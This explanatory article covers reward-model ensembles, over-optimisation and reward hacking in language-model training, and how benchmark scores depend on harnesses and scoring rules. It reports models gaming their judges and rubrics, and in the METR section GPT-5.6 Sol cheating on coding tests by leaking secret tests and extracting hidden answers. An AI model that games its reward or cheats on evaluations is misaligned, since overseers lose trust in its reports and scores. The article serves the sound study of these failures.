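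*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known solution to this problem, in which the ideal trained model gives answer $a$ with probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$. If the reward model overrates an answer by $\Delta$, training therefore multiplies that answer's odds, relative to correctly scored answers, by an extra $e^{\Delta/\beta}$.

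The rule for combining scores is therefore very important. Suppose answers of some odd type deserve a 6. Judges A and B give them a 6, judge C gives them a 9, and all three score everything else correctly.

| Rule | Error in the combined score | Extra odds, $\beta = 1$ | Extra odds, $\beta = 0.5$ | Extra odds, $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of | 3 | 20 | 403 | about 163,000 |
| Average | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 |
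| Median or worst-of | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all three judges gave these answers a 9, the first row would apply to every rule. The table describes ideal optimisation, which real training may not reach. In tests on summarisation and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling came close to the ideal trade-off between reward and divergence, while PPO and GRPO fell well short of it.

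### The precedent in value learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers met this problem before anyone trained language models with judges. In *Q-learning*, an agent estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, it moves this estimate towards

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward it just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ (slightly below 1) discounts later rewards. The estimates are noisy, so the maximum tends to pick an action whose value is too high, as van Hasselt showed in *Double Q-learning* (2010). This is the optimizer's curse again, but here each inflated value also feeds into the next estimate. If every step added an error of 0.01 and $\gamma$ were 0.99, the errors would build up to 0.99.

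Van Hasselt proposed keeping two sets of estimates, each based on separate experience. One set is used to choose the action and the other to estimate its value. The second set's errors don't affect the choice, so its estimate for the chosen action is right on average, like the fresh votes on Chatbot Arena. But the chosen action may not be the best one, so this method can underestimate the best action's value.

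Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, studied agents in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. They proved that, under some basic assumptions, overestimation still occurs even though the actor only shifts gradually towards actions with high estimates and never takes an explicit maximum. They also compared a critic's estimates with the rewards the agent later earned in two simulated walking tasks, and the estimates were clearly too high.

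A popular version of the double method hardly helped, because its two networks were too similar. Two separately trained critics did better but still overestimated, since they learned from the same stored experience and from each other's outputs. In the terms used here, the critics shared errors. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore took the lower of the two values:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q_1(s', a'),\, Q_2(s', a')\big),$$

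where $a'$ is the action that the actor would choose. They call this *clipped double Q-learning*, and their full algorithm is TD3. It performed better than the best existing methods in every environment they tested.

This worst-of rule can give values that are too low. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this because underestimates spread less than overestimates. The agent chooses overrated actions, so their inflated values feed into other estimates, but it tends to avoid underrated ones. Taking the minimum also steers the agent towards situations where the critics are precise, because the lower of two noisy values is lower on average when the noise is greater. Later researchers have tried to reduce the underestimation. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) describes one method, which uses a weighted mixture of the minimum and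 the average.

The comparison with language models is limited because a TD3 agent that tries an overrated action receives the real reward, which helps to correct the critics. A reward model usually stays fixed while the language model trains against it, so the language model can exploit the same errors throughout training.

### Averages, minimums and penalties

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining reward models for language models: the average, the minimum and an *uncertainty-weighted* score, which subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their average. With $\bar p(a)$ as the average of the $k$ scores, the third rule is:

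$$M_{\text{uncertainty}}(a) = \bar p(a) - \lambda\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(p_i(a) - \bar p(a)\big)^2.$$

For scores of 6, 5 and 9 with $\lambda = 0.5$, the uncertainty-weighted score is 5.22, slightly above the minimum. If C's score rises from 9 to 10, the uncertainty-weighted score falls to 4.67, so a model that exploits only C's errors can lower its combined score by raising C's score further. The rule also depends on the units. If every score were ten times larger, the penalty would be a hundred times larger, and $\lambda$ would have to change.

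The experiment followed a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced in 2023:

1. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, stood in for the target. It labelled pairs of answers.
2. Coste and colleagues trained five much smaller reward models on those labels, with 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. All five used the same data and the same pretrained network. Only the random seed differed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.
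3. In one version, they first flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree about that much.
4. They optimised a language model against the five scores and checked the results with the large reward model.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per question, taking the judges' average, minimum or uncertainty-weighted score worked better than using a single judge did on average. The improvement was up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the uncertainty-weighted score showed no over-optimisation. The average over-optimised with noisy labels because one judge's large error can still raise it.

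PPO was harder to control. Taking the minimum score or penalising uncertainty reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$). A single judge needed a KL penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably limited performance.

These results favour conservative rules, but the experiment's design suited them. The flipped labels were random, and the same model labelled the answers and checked the results. The experiment did not include the kind of consistent bias that real annotators can have, such as a preference for long answers, which would mislead all five judges in the same direction.

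### Different seeds, same mistakes

*Helping or Herding?*, from researchers at Google, used human preferences and tested how much it matters which pretrained model a reward model starts from. The researchers pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

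The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half of the time. Each reward model also rated its own picks more highly than the others did. This gap was much smaller between models from the same pretraining run, which suggests that they had inherited some of the same errors.

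The researchers then built ensembles of five. One kind had five pretraining seeds, and the other had one pretraining seed and five fine-tuning seeds. For summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling, the largest judges beat the starting model's output this often, using the average score:

| Judges | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single judge | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

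With reinforcement learning, over-optimisation was also rarest for ensembles whose models were pretrained with different seeds. However, pretraining five models takes far more compute than fine-tuning one model five times.

The results also depended on the evaluator. One evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the judges. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on this data, and it detected more over-optimisation. The larger reward model probably shared some of the judges' errors and so missed cases where the language model being trained exploited them.

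Some failures survived every ensemble:

- An assistant trained for helpfulness came to write about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- A summariser trained on human preferences doubled the length of its summaries and copied much more of the original text.
- A summariser trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

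All five judges rewarded these habits. The researchers suggest that the answers had moved so far from the training data that every judge extrapolated in the same wrong way. Disagreement among the judges was a useful warning only near the training data. These findings are less optimistic than those of Coste and colleagues, and random label noise doesn't produce this sort of shared error.

Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards. Later work has often tried to get the benefit of several reward models with the compute of one. WARM averages the parameters of several reward models instead of their scores. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) train a reward model with eight small expert networks in each layer and then merge the experts. When six routed experts were active for each word fragment during training, the merged model generally led to higher scores from a larger reward model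 than WARM did, or than an ensemble of four reward models did under any of the three combination rules above.

Over-optimisation was milder but still occurred, since the larger reward model's scores fell after peaking. The judges being compared were also weak. On a standard test of which answer people find more helpful, the single baseline judge agreed with people 44.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. The ensembles reached about 55% and the best merged model 57.6%. The larger reward model used to check the results was trained on the same preference data, as was the first evaluator in *Helping or Herding?*

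### What the lowest score costs

Taking the minimum score worked well in Coste and colleagues' experiment, but *Helping or Herding?* found it generally inferior to the other rules. It slightly outperformed the average only when smaller judges picked Reddit summaries. Taking the minimum has several drawbacks that averaging avoids or reduces.

The judges need a common scale. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score for a question changes none of its predictions. Suppose judge A scores two answers 2 and 1, while judge B scores them 10 and 13. Taking the minimum gives 2 and 1, so B's scores have no effect. Taking the maximum would discard A's scores instead, and the median can have the same problem when there are more than two judges. Averaging gives 6 and 7, and adding a constant to all of one judge's scores would not change that ranking.

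*Helping or Herding?* adds a penalty during training that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. This gives the judges a similar zero point, though one judge's scores may still spread out more than another's. A deeper problem, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out, is that preference pairs record which answer someone preferred but not by how much, so a reward model can fit them perfectly while its scores are arbitrarily far from the true values.

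One noisy judge can also dominate the minimum. Suppose the errors of A and B have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and C's have a standard deviation of 3. C then gives the lowest score about 46% of the time. The error in the minimum has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, compared with 1.0 for the average and 0.5 for the median, so the minimum is a poor choice when one judge is much less reliable than the rest and nobody knows which one.

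Requiring an answer to pass several judges can also slow learning. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 20% of the time, and GRPO samples eight answers. The judges never pass a wrong answer, but each fails a correct one 20% of the time, independently of the others. With one judge, there is a 25% chance that all eight answers fail. If an answer has to pass three judges, that chance rises to 42%. When all eight get the same score, none is above the group's average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

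Taking the minimum score or applying an uncertainty penalty may penalize unusual answers most. Judges can disagree about a good answer of a kind they have rarely seen, and both methods then push the model back towards familiar answers. This is sensible when an unusual answer exploits the judges' errors, but the scores can't distinguish such an answer from a good one.

### Why the judges' scores cannot reveal a shared error

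Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much an ensemble can achieve. In the simplest version of their model, judge $i$'s error on an answer is $c + u_i$, where $c$ is an error that all $J$ judges share and $u_i$ belongs to that judge alone. If these errors are independent and right on average, then

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

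Disagreement here means the variance of the judges' scores for one answer. Averaging the scores reduces the judges' individual errors but not $c$, the error they share. Disagreement depends only on the individual errors, so judges can agree closely when all of them are wrong, and their average can be very accurate even when they disagree widely.

The *effective number of judges* is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate. If any two judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, it is

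$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, four judges are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and nine are equivalent to 1.8. Adding more judges cannot raise this number above $1/\rho$, which is 2. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used the same formula for its panel.

Next, Afrin and Shihab consider a search that generates $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. Let $v$ be the variance of the average error, and suppose that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with that variance. Apart from any constant error on the question, the winner's expected overstatement is at most

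$$\sqrt{2v \log K},$$

and its quality falls short of the best answer's by at most twice as much on average. For four judges with $\rho = 0.5$ and individual errors of variance 1, $v$ is 0.625. The limit on the overstatement is then 2.4 points for 100 answers and 3.4 for 10,000.

These are upper limits and can be very loose. In simulations of 120 settings, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its limit. The guarantee also depends on large errors staying rare. It still holds when the search uses earlier scores to choose later answers, provided large errors remain just as rare given everything that has happened so far. A model that learns to exploit its judges can break that condition, and Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that their result doesn't cover training where this happens.

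Their most general result needs no assumption about the size of the errors. Suppose three judges all give a long answer an 8 and a short one a 6. Perhaps the long answer really is two points better. Alternatively, both deserve a 6, and all three judges overrate long answers by two points. The scores are identical in both cases, so nothing computed from them can tell the cases apart. The general proof has the same form:

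1. Write each judge's score as $p_i(a) = q(a) + e_i(a)$.
2. Choose any function $h(a)$ that averages zero over the answers.
3. Replace the quality by $q(a) + h(a)$ and every judge's error by $e_i(a) - h(a)$.
4. The two changes cancel, so every score is the same as before, although the quality and the shared error are different.

Developers need outside evidence, or some further assumption about how the judges go wrong. One better judge isn't enough, because if its scores contain random noise with variance $\tau^2$, subtracting them from the other judges' scores makes those judges appear to share an extra error of variance $\tau^2$. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can remove this distortion if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. Finding two such measures is difficult. When they compared two reward models from different families, the models'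 rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

They also tested real reward models. Four judges from three model families had an effective number of only about 1.5. For two small language models writing 32 answers per question, using four judges instead of one cut the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 and from 1.27 to 0.69, respectively. The loss of quality fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Quality was measured with another reward model, and each figure comes from a single panel, so these results are suggestive at most.

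A second test used mathematics problems with known answers and compared six ways of using five judges. On 120 test problems with 32 answers each, the minimum picked a correct answer 13 times, the plain average 12 times and the best single judge 9 times. No rule was reliably better than the average. Across all possible panels, five judges picked a correct answer more often than one, by only 2.8 percentage points. The language model solved just 3% of the problems per attempt, so there were few correct answers to find and the test could easily have missed a modest difference between rules.

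Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a result that seems more hopeful. If a language model trains optimally on the average of $n$ reward models, the gap between its true reward and the best achievable reward shrinks at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the number of reward models roughly halves the gap.

The theorem assumes that scores are bounded and that the reward models are independent draws from a process that is right on average for every answer. This excludes what Afrin and Shihab call shared error, which averaging does not remove. The theorem covers errors such as random label noise, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work. The two theories are compatible, but the shared failures in *Helping or Herding?* suggest that the theorem's main assumption is often false in practice.

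### Rewards built from several checks

Training now often uses several rewards for different aspects of an answer, such as accuracy, format and length. According to *DVAO* (2026), developers usually add them with fixed weights. This weighted sum is the average rule from the previous section, under which a model could put all its effort into the task with the best return.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that when rewards are added together, GRPO introduces its own bias towards the ones that vary most. Suppose the scores for clear writing and accuracy are independent, with standard deviations of 3 and 1 within a group of answers. The writing score then accounts for 90% of the variance in the total, so it largely determines which answers training reinforces. *MO-GRPO* fixes this by rescaling each reward by its spread. In tests on simple decision problems, translation and instruction following, the rescaled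 version consistently avoided the gaming seen with plain GRPO.

Equal spread doesn't make two goals equally hard, though. *GDPO* (2026) reports that if one goal is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it whatever the weights. Raising the weight on the hard goal may not be enough. Its researchers instead made the easy reward depend on the hard one:

$$r_{\text{easy}}'(a) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}}(a) & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}}(a) \ge t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

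For example, an answer would get credit for being short only if it was also accurate enough. Models trained this way did better on the hard goal than models trained only with a larger weight on that goal. The condition works like the "and" rule and has a similar drawback, because a model that rarely reaches the threshold gets little guidance on the easy goal.

A *rubric* takes the idea of several checks further. It is a list of criteria for an answer, and a language model decides whether the answer meets each one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which $s_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight:

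$$R(a) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, s_j(a)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the right diagnosis, 2 for mentioning side effects, 2 for advising when to see a doctor and 1 for a kind tone. An answer with the wrong diagnosis can still earn half the points by meeting the other three criteria, all of which a model could satisfy with stock sentences. It would lose no points for padding or for false statements that no criterion covers.

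The model can exploit either the judge or the rubric. To detect exploitation of the judge, *Rubric Dropout* has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers, and counts the criteria that only the training judge accepts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly compared a weak judge with stronger ones on medical questions. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers*, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39% early in training with the weak judge to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

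The strong judge didn't solve the second problem. Three frontier models compared answers from the model trained with that judge to answers from the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged the answers as a whole without it. The trained model had met the rubric's criteria at the expense of qualities the rubric didn't list, such as precision, relevance and brevity. The same frontier models made both comparisons, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal. They may still have biases, though, and people might have judged the answers differently.

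These experiments support the idea that models drift towards rewards that are easy to earn, but the easiest trick isn't always the first one they find. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a test environment in which researchers plant a known bias in the judge and watch whether training exploits it. *Checking the Checkers* reports that models took between 68 and 478 training steps to exploit six of eight planted biases, and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely connected with the task took longer. A model can't learn a trick that never appears in the answers it tries, however easy it would be.

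This affects the previous section's calculations of how hard it is to fool a judge, because that difficulty includes finding a trick that works. A model can train for a long time before it happens to produce one, so a short training run without any gaming is weak evidence that a panel is safe in a longer one.

Stronger judges can also make gaming harder to detect. In another experiment that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, models learned to fool ordinary language-model judges of every size. A model trained with judges that reasoned before scoring also fooled the better judge used to check the results. That model won 89.6% of its comparisons in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark graded by a language model.

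## Choosing the metric, the test set-up and the scoring rule

Training adjusts a model to do well by whatever judges it. After training, the model is fixed, but testers still choose how much it can remember during a task, how long it can think, and what counts as a success. With two harnesses, six thinking-time settings and three scoring rules, a developer would have 36 scores for one model. All 36 could be accurate, and the developer could publish whichever it preferred.

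These scores differ from the lucky ones on Chatbot Arena, where fresh votes removed the overstatement. If a model scores higher because a harness lets it remember more, it will probably score higher again when someone repeats the test. More data makes each of the 36 scores more precise but doesn't show which one to use.

### Twelve scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who completed the same level. ARC Prize publishes some of the games and keeps others back for official scores.

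When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize listed twelve scores for it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores covered two harnesses and six levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
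| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one request to the next. With the Standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's models, Astra keeps the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, the software summarises it so the model can carry on. Developers call this *compaction*.

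Reasoning effort affects scores a great deal with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, so the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 to 80 points depending on the effort setting. Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run for each score, so we can't tell from the table whether this was luck.

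The same policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, yet all twelve runs cost more than $17,000. Anyone comparing Astra with an older model should check that the older model had a similar budget.

### Did the official harness understate OpenAI's models?

OpenAI had objected to the official harness before it released Astra. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two of its employees examined why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%. They found two causes:

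- After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each time.
- Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages, so Sol also lost sight of its early moves.

When the reasoning was kept and compaction replaced the dropped messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that a test without these settings is a poor guide to how its models perform in real use, because it uses the settings both in training and in its own products.

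ARC Prize replies that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games through that interface. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them.

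ARC Prize also says that it tries to give people and models the same test, but this aim doesn't clearly favour either harness. Its human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, though they had no scratch pad. With the Standard harness, Astra has a scratch pad but can't remember its earlier thinking. The Provider Adapter is closer to the human test in that it gives Astra a memory, although no person has a memory that OpenAI's engineers designed for long tasks.

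Special harnesses call for caution because an engineer who knows the games can build the solutions into the software. ARC Prize tried this by putting as much human insight as it could into its "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored 95.3% on the public games, according to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The news site The Decoder describes another test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

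According to the software firm Noqta, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses made to solve the benchmark but allows general settings that are open to every customer. The Provider Adapter is allowed under this rule, because its settings are ordinary product features and Astra's scores come from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. The main objection is to how people compared the result with others.

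### The comparison that spread

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9% in its opening section. The results table compares this with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, which changes two settings to match real use more closely.

According to a note under the table, each score is the highest achieved at any effort level. This best-of rule made little difference here. The six Provider Adapter scores average 98.3%, so taking the highest, 99.9%, added 1.6 points, whereas the choice of harness added 37. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%. That figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, and 99.9% matches its result at high effort, so OpenAI probably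 switched to the better of two results it already had.

Many news outlets then compared 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, admits it did the same and now says the right comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. The results from July allow another rough comparison, in which both models keep their reasoning but play different games.

| Comparison | Astra | Sol | Difference in points | What differs besides the model |
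|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the news | 99.9% | 7.8% | 92.1 | harness |
| Both with the Standard harness | 62.7% | 7.8% | 54.9 | nothing obvious |
| Both with reasoning kept and compaction | 99.9% | 38.3% | 61.6 | games (Sol played the public ones) |

Astra does much better than Sol in every row, so the mismatched comparison exaggerated a real advance. Of the 92-point gap, 55 points are the difference between the two models under the Standard harness, and the other 37 come from changing Astra's harness. The comparison with Claude Opus 5 also needs care, because TNW reports that a harness built by the chip company Nvidia took that model from 30.2% to clearing every level.

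The human figures depend on the metric too. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, which is a measure of whether they can finish them. From ARC Prize's logs of the public games, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on a measure of how efficiently they played. One could therefore describe a model that scores 60% as well short of human ability or as ahead of the average tester, depending on which figure one chooses.

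### Three scores for a model that cheats

A tester can also get several results from one set of tasks in one harness, depending on how they score unusual cases. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half of the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

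Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then calculated the horizon under three rules.

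| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure (METR's default) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | over 270 hours | – |

A small invented example shows where the differences come from. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task and has three honest successes, four cheats and three failures. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if the tester discards them and 70% if they count as successes. With $s$ honest successes, $c$ cheats and $f$ failures,

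$$\frac{s}{s+c+f} \;\le\; \frac{s}{s+f} \;\le\; \frac{s+c}{s+c+f},$$

so the three success rates always come in this order.

A time horizon magnifies such differences. Let the odds of success on a task of length $t$ be $(h/t)^b$, where $h$ is the horizon and $b$ describes how quickly tasks get harder as they get longer. If a change of scoring rule multiplies the odds by $m$ at every length, the new odds are

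$$m\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^b = \left(\frac{m^{1/b}\,h}{t}\right)^b,$$

so the horizon grows by a factor of $m^{1/b}$. Going from 30% to 70% multiplies the odds by 5.4. If $b = 1$, doubling a task's length halves the odds, and the horizon also grows 5.4-fold. If $b = 0.5$, the odds fall more slowly, and the horizon grows about 30-fold. In METR's results it grew at least 24-fold between the first rule and the last.

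METR endorsed none of the three figures. The highest is far outside the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. Discarding the cheats left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The default figure still depends on how many of the cheats METR detected, and METR believes the wording of the prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

Counting every cheat as a failure understates Sol's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding cheats overstates its ability if it cheated mainly where it couldn't find an honest solution, because the remaining attempts are then the ones it was better at.

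A company selling a coding assistant would prefer the longest horizon, while one that wants to avoid extra safeguards would prefer the shortest. METR had less room to choose because it already had a default rule. It also published the other two results, so readers could see how much the result depended on that rule.

METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge whether Sol was dangerous. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. That judgement was not fully independent, because OpenAI supplied the other scores. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

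### How much the settings matter elsewhere

ARC-AGI-3 and Sol could be extreme cases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many public benchmarks, has collected figures on how much ordinary choices change a score.

| What changed | Test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and sampling temperature (how random the answers are) | GPQA-Diamond, 198 science questions | 74% to 80% |
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | up to 11 points for GPT-5, up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking |
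| Programming interface used to reach the model | tau-bench, simulated customer service | 23 points, according to the developer MiniMax |
| Company hosting the model | GPQA-Diamond, with the model GLM-4.6 | about 80% to under 40% |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI found that the differences between the scores, which ranged from 74% to 80%, were not statistically significant, and it saw about as much variation when it kept the settings fixed. With 198 questions, a single score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 points. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* nonetheless attributes the range to the settings.

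The difference in the last row, which The Decoder took from Epoch AI's charts, is far too large to be noise, but much of it doesn't reflect intelligence. Some hosting companies cut answers short, returned empty ones or refused requests because too many had arrived at once. In this experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed. That is reasonable for comparing hosting companies, but when Epoch AI compares models, it normally removes such errors before reporting a score.

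Leaving out the failed cases raises the same question as METR's discarded cheats. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical trouble with the rest. Suppose a model solved 70% of the 477. Its score on all 500 would be 66.8% if it failed every missing problem and 71.4% if it solved every one. Even that narrow range could reverse the order of two close competitors.

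Testing every model with the same settings can favour the models that happen to suit those settings. For example, Epoch AI describes accessing OpenAI's models through an interface called Chat Completions, but OpenAI reports scores up to 3% higher on SWE-bench Verified through its newer interface. Using separate settings for each model lets testers keep adjusting them until the score looks good. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models, and the leading commercial products for finding out what the best systems can do.

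Developers rarely seem to overstate their results systematically on simple tests. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for models released between 2023 and 2025 with scores from its own standardised runs, and most matched closely. This finding may not carry over to tests of agents, because GPQA is a multiple-choice test that needs no tools or memory and so has few settings to choose from.

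### Whose settings the rivals get

Developers usually publish a new model's scores in a table beside those of its competitors. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, examined four such tables from one week in September 2026 and found that they combined results from several sources, although such tables look like the result of one experiment. Google and Meta tested their own models but took many of the competitors' scores from public leaderboards or the competitors' announcements.

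Reusing a published score is fine if the test was the same. Marie is concerned that the new model may be freshly tested with the latest harness and the highest effort level, while its rivals are represented by older scores from weaker settings.

The same model can then have very different scores in different companies' tables. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus 5 led in both tables, so the choice of table affects the scores and the size of the lead more than the ranking. A company could easily reverse the ranking by comparing its own new model's score from one set-up with a rival's score from the other.

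Claude Opus 5 scores 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in Anthropic's table and 68.3% in Meta's. OpenAI gives 70.2% and explains part of the difference. It used a subset of the tasks that works without internet access, and the official settings for the Claude models instead of Anthropic's modified tasks and grading. A reader who skipped the footnotes would probably attribute the differences to error.

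A developer can also choose which of its own older models to compare with. In October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, criticised Google's safety report on its new model for switching between two predecessors so that the new one always came out ahead. He found the clearest case in the results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If the new model scores $n$ and the older ones score $o_1$ and $o_2$, with high scores being good, the most favourable improvement is

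$$\max(n - o_1,\; n - o_2) = n - \min(o_1, o_2).$$

A researcher who can choose which of two older models to compare a new model with can show an improvement if the new model beats the worse of the two. If the older models scored 60 and 80, a new model that scored 65 would be five points better than the first and 15 points worse than the second.

### When the definitions themselves conflict

In the cases so far, people broadly agree on what they want to measure, but they often disagree about how to define fairness. Several reasonable definitions can be impossible to satisfy together.

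Suppose a bank uses a program to decide who gets a loan, and 100 people from each of two groups apply. In Group 1, 60 would repay the loan, and in Group 2, 30 would. The table below is a *confusion matrix*, which counts the right and wrong decisions of each kind.

| | Group 1 approved | Group 1 rejected | Group 2 approved | Group 2 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 45 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
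| Would default | 15 | 25 | 5 | 65 |

From these counts, the bank can calculate several measures of fairness.

| Measure | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of approved applicants who repay (precision) | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 70% | 80% | 10 |
| Share of good borrowers approved (true positive rate) | 75% | 50% | 25 |
| Share of defaulters approved (false positive rate) | 37.5% | 7.1% | 30.4 |
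| Share of all applicants approved | 60% | 20% | 40 |

The program's approvals are equally reliable in both groups, so it perfectly meets one definition of fairness. It fails another, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups, because it rejects a quarter of them in Group 1 and half in Group 2. The bank can truthfully publish only the first result.

Precision is the easiest measure to check, because the bank knows which approved customers repaid. It never finds out what the rejected ones would have done, so the whole confusion matrix can be filled in only for an invented example. A bank that reports precision may therefore be choosing the favourable measure, or just the one its records allow.

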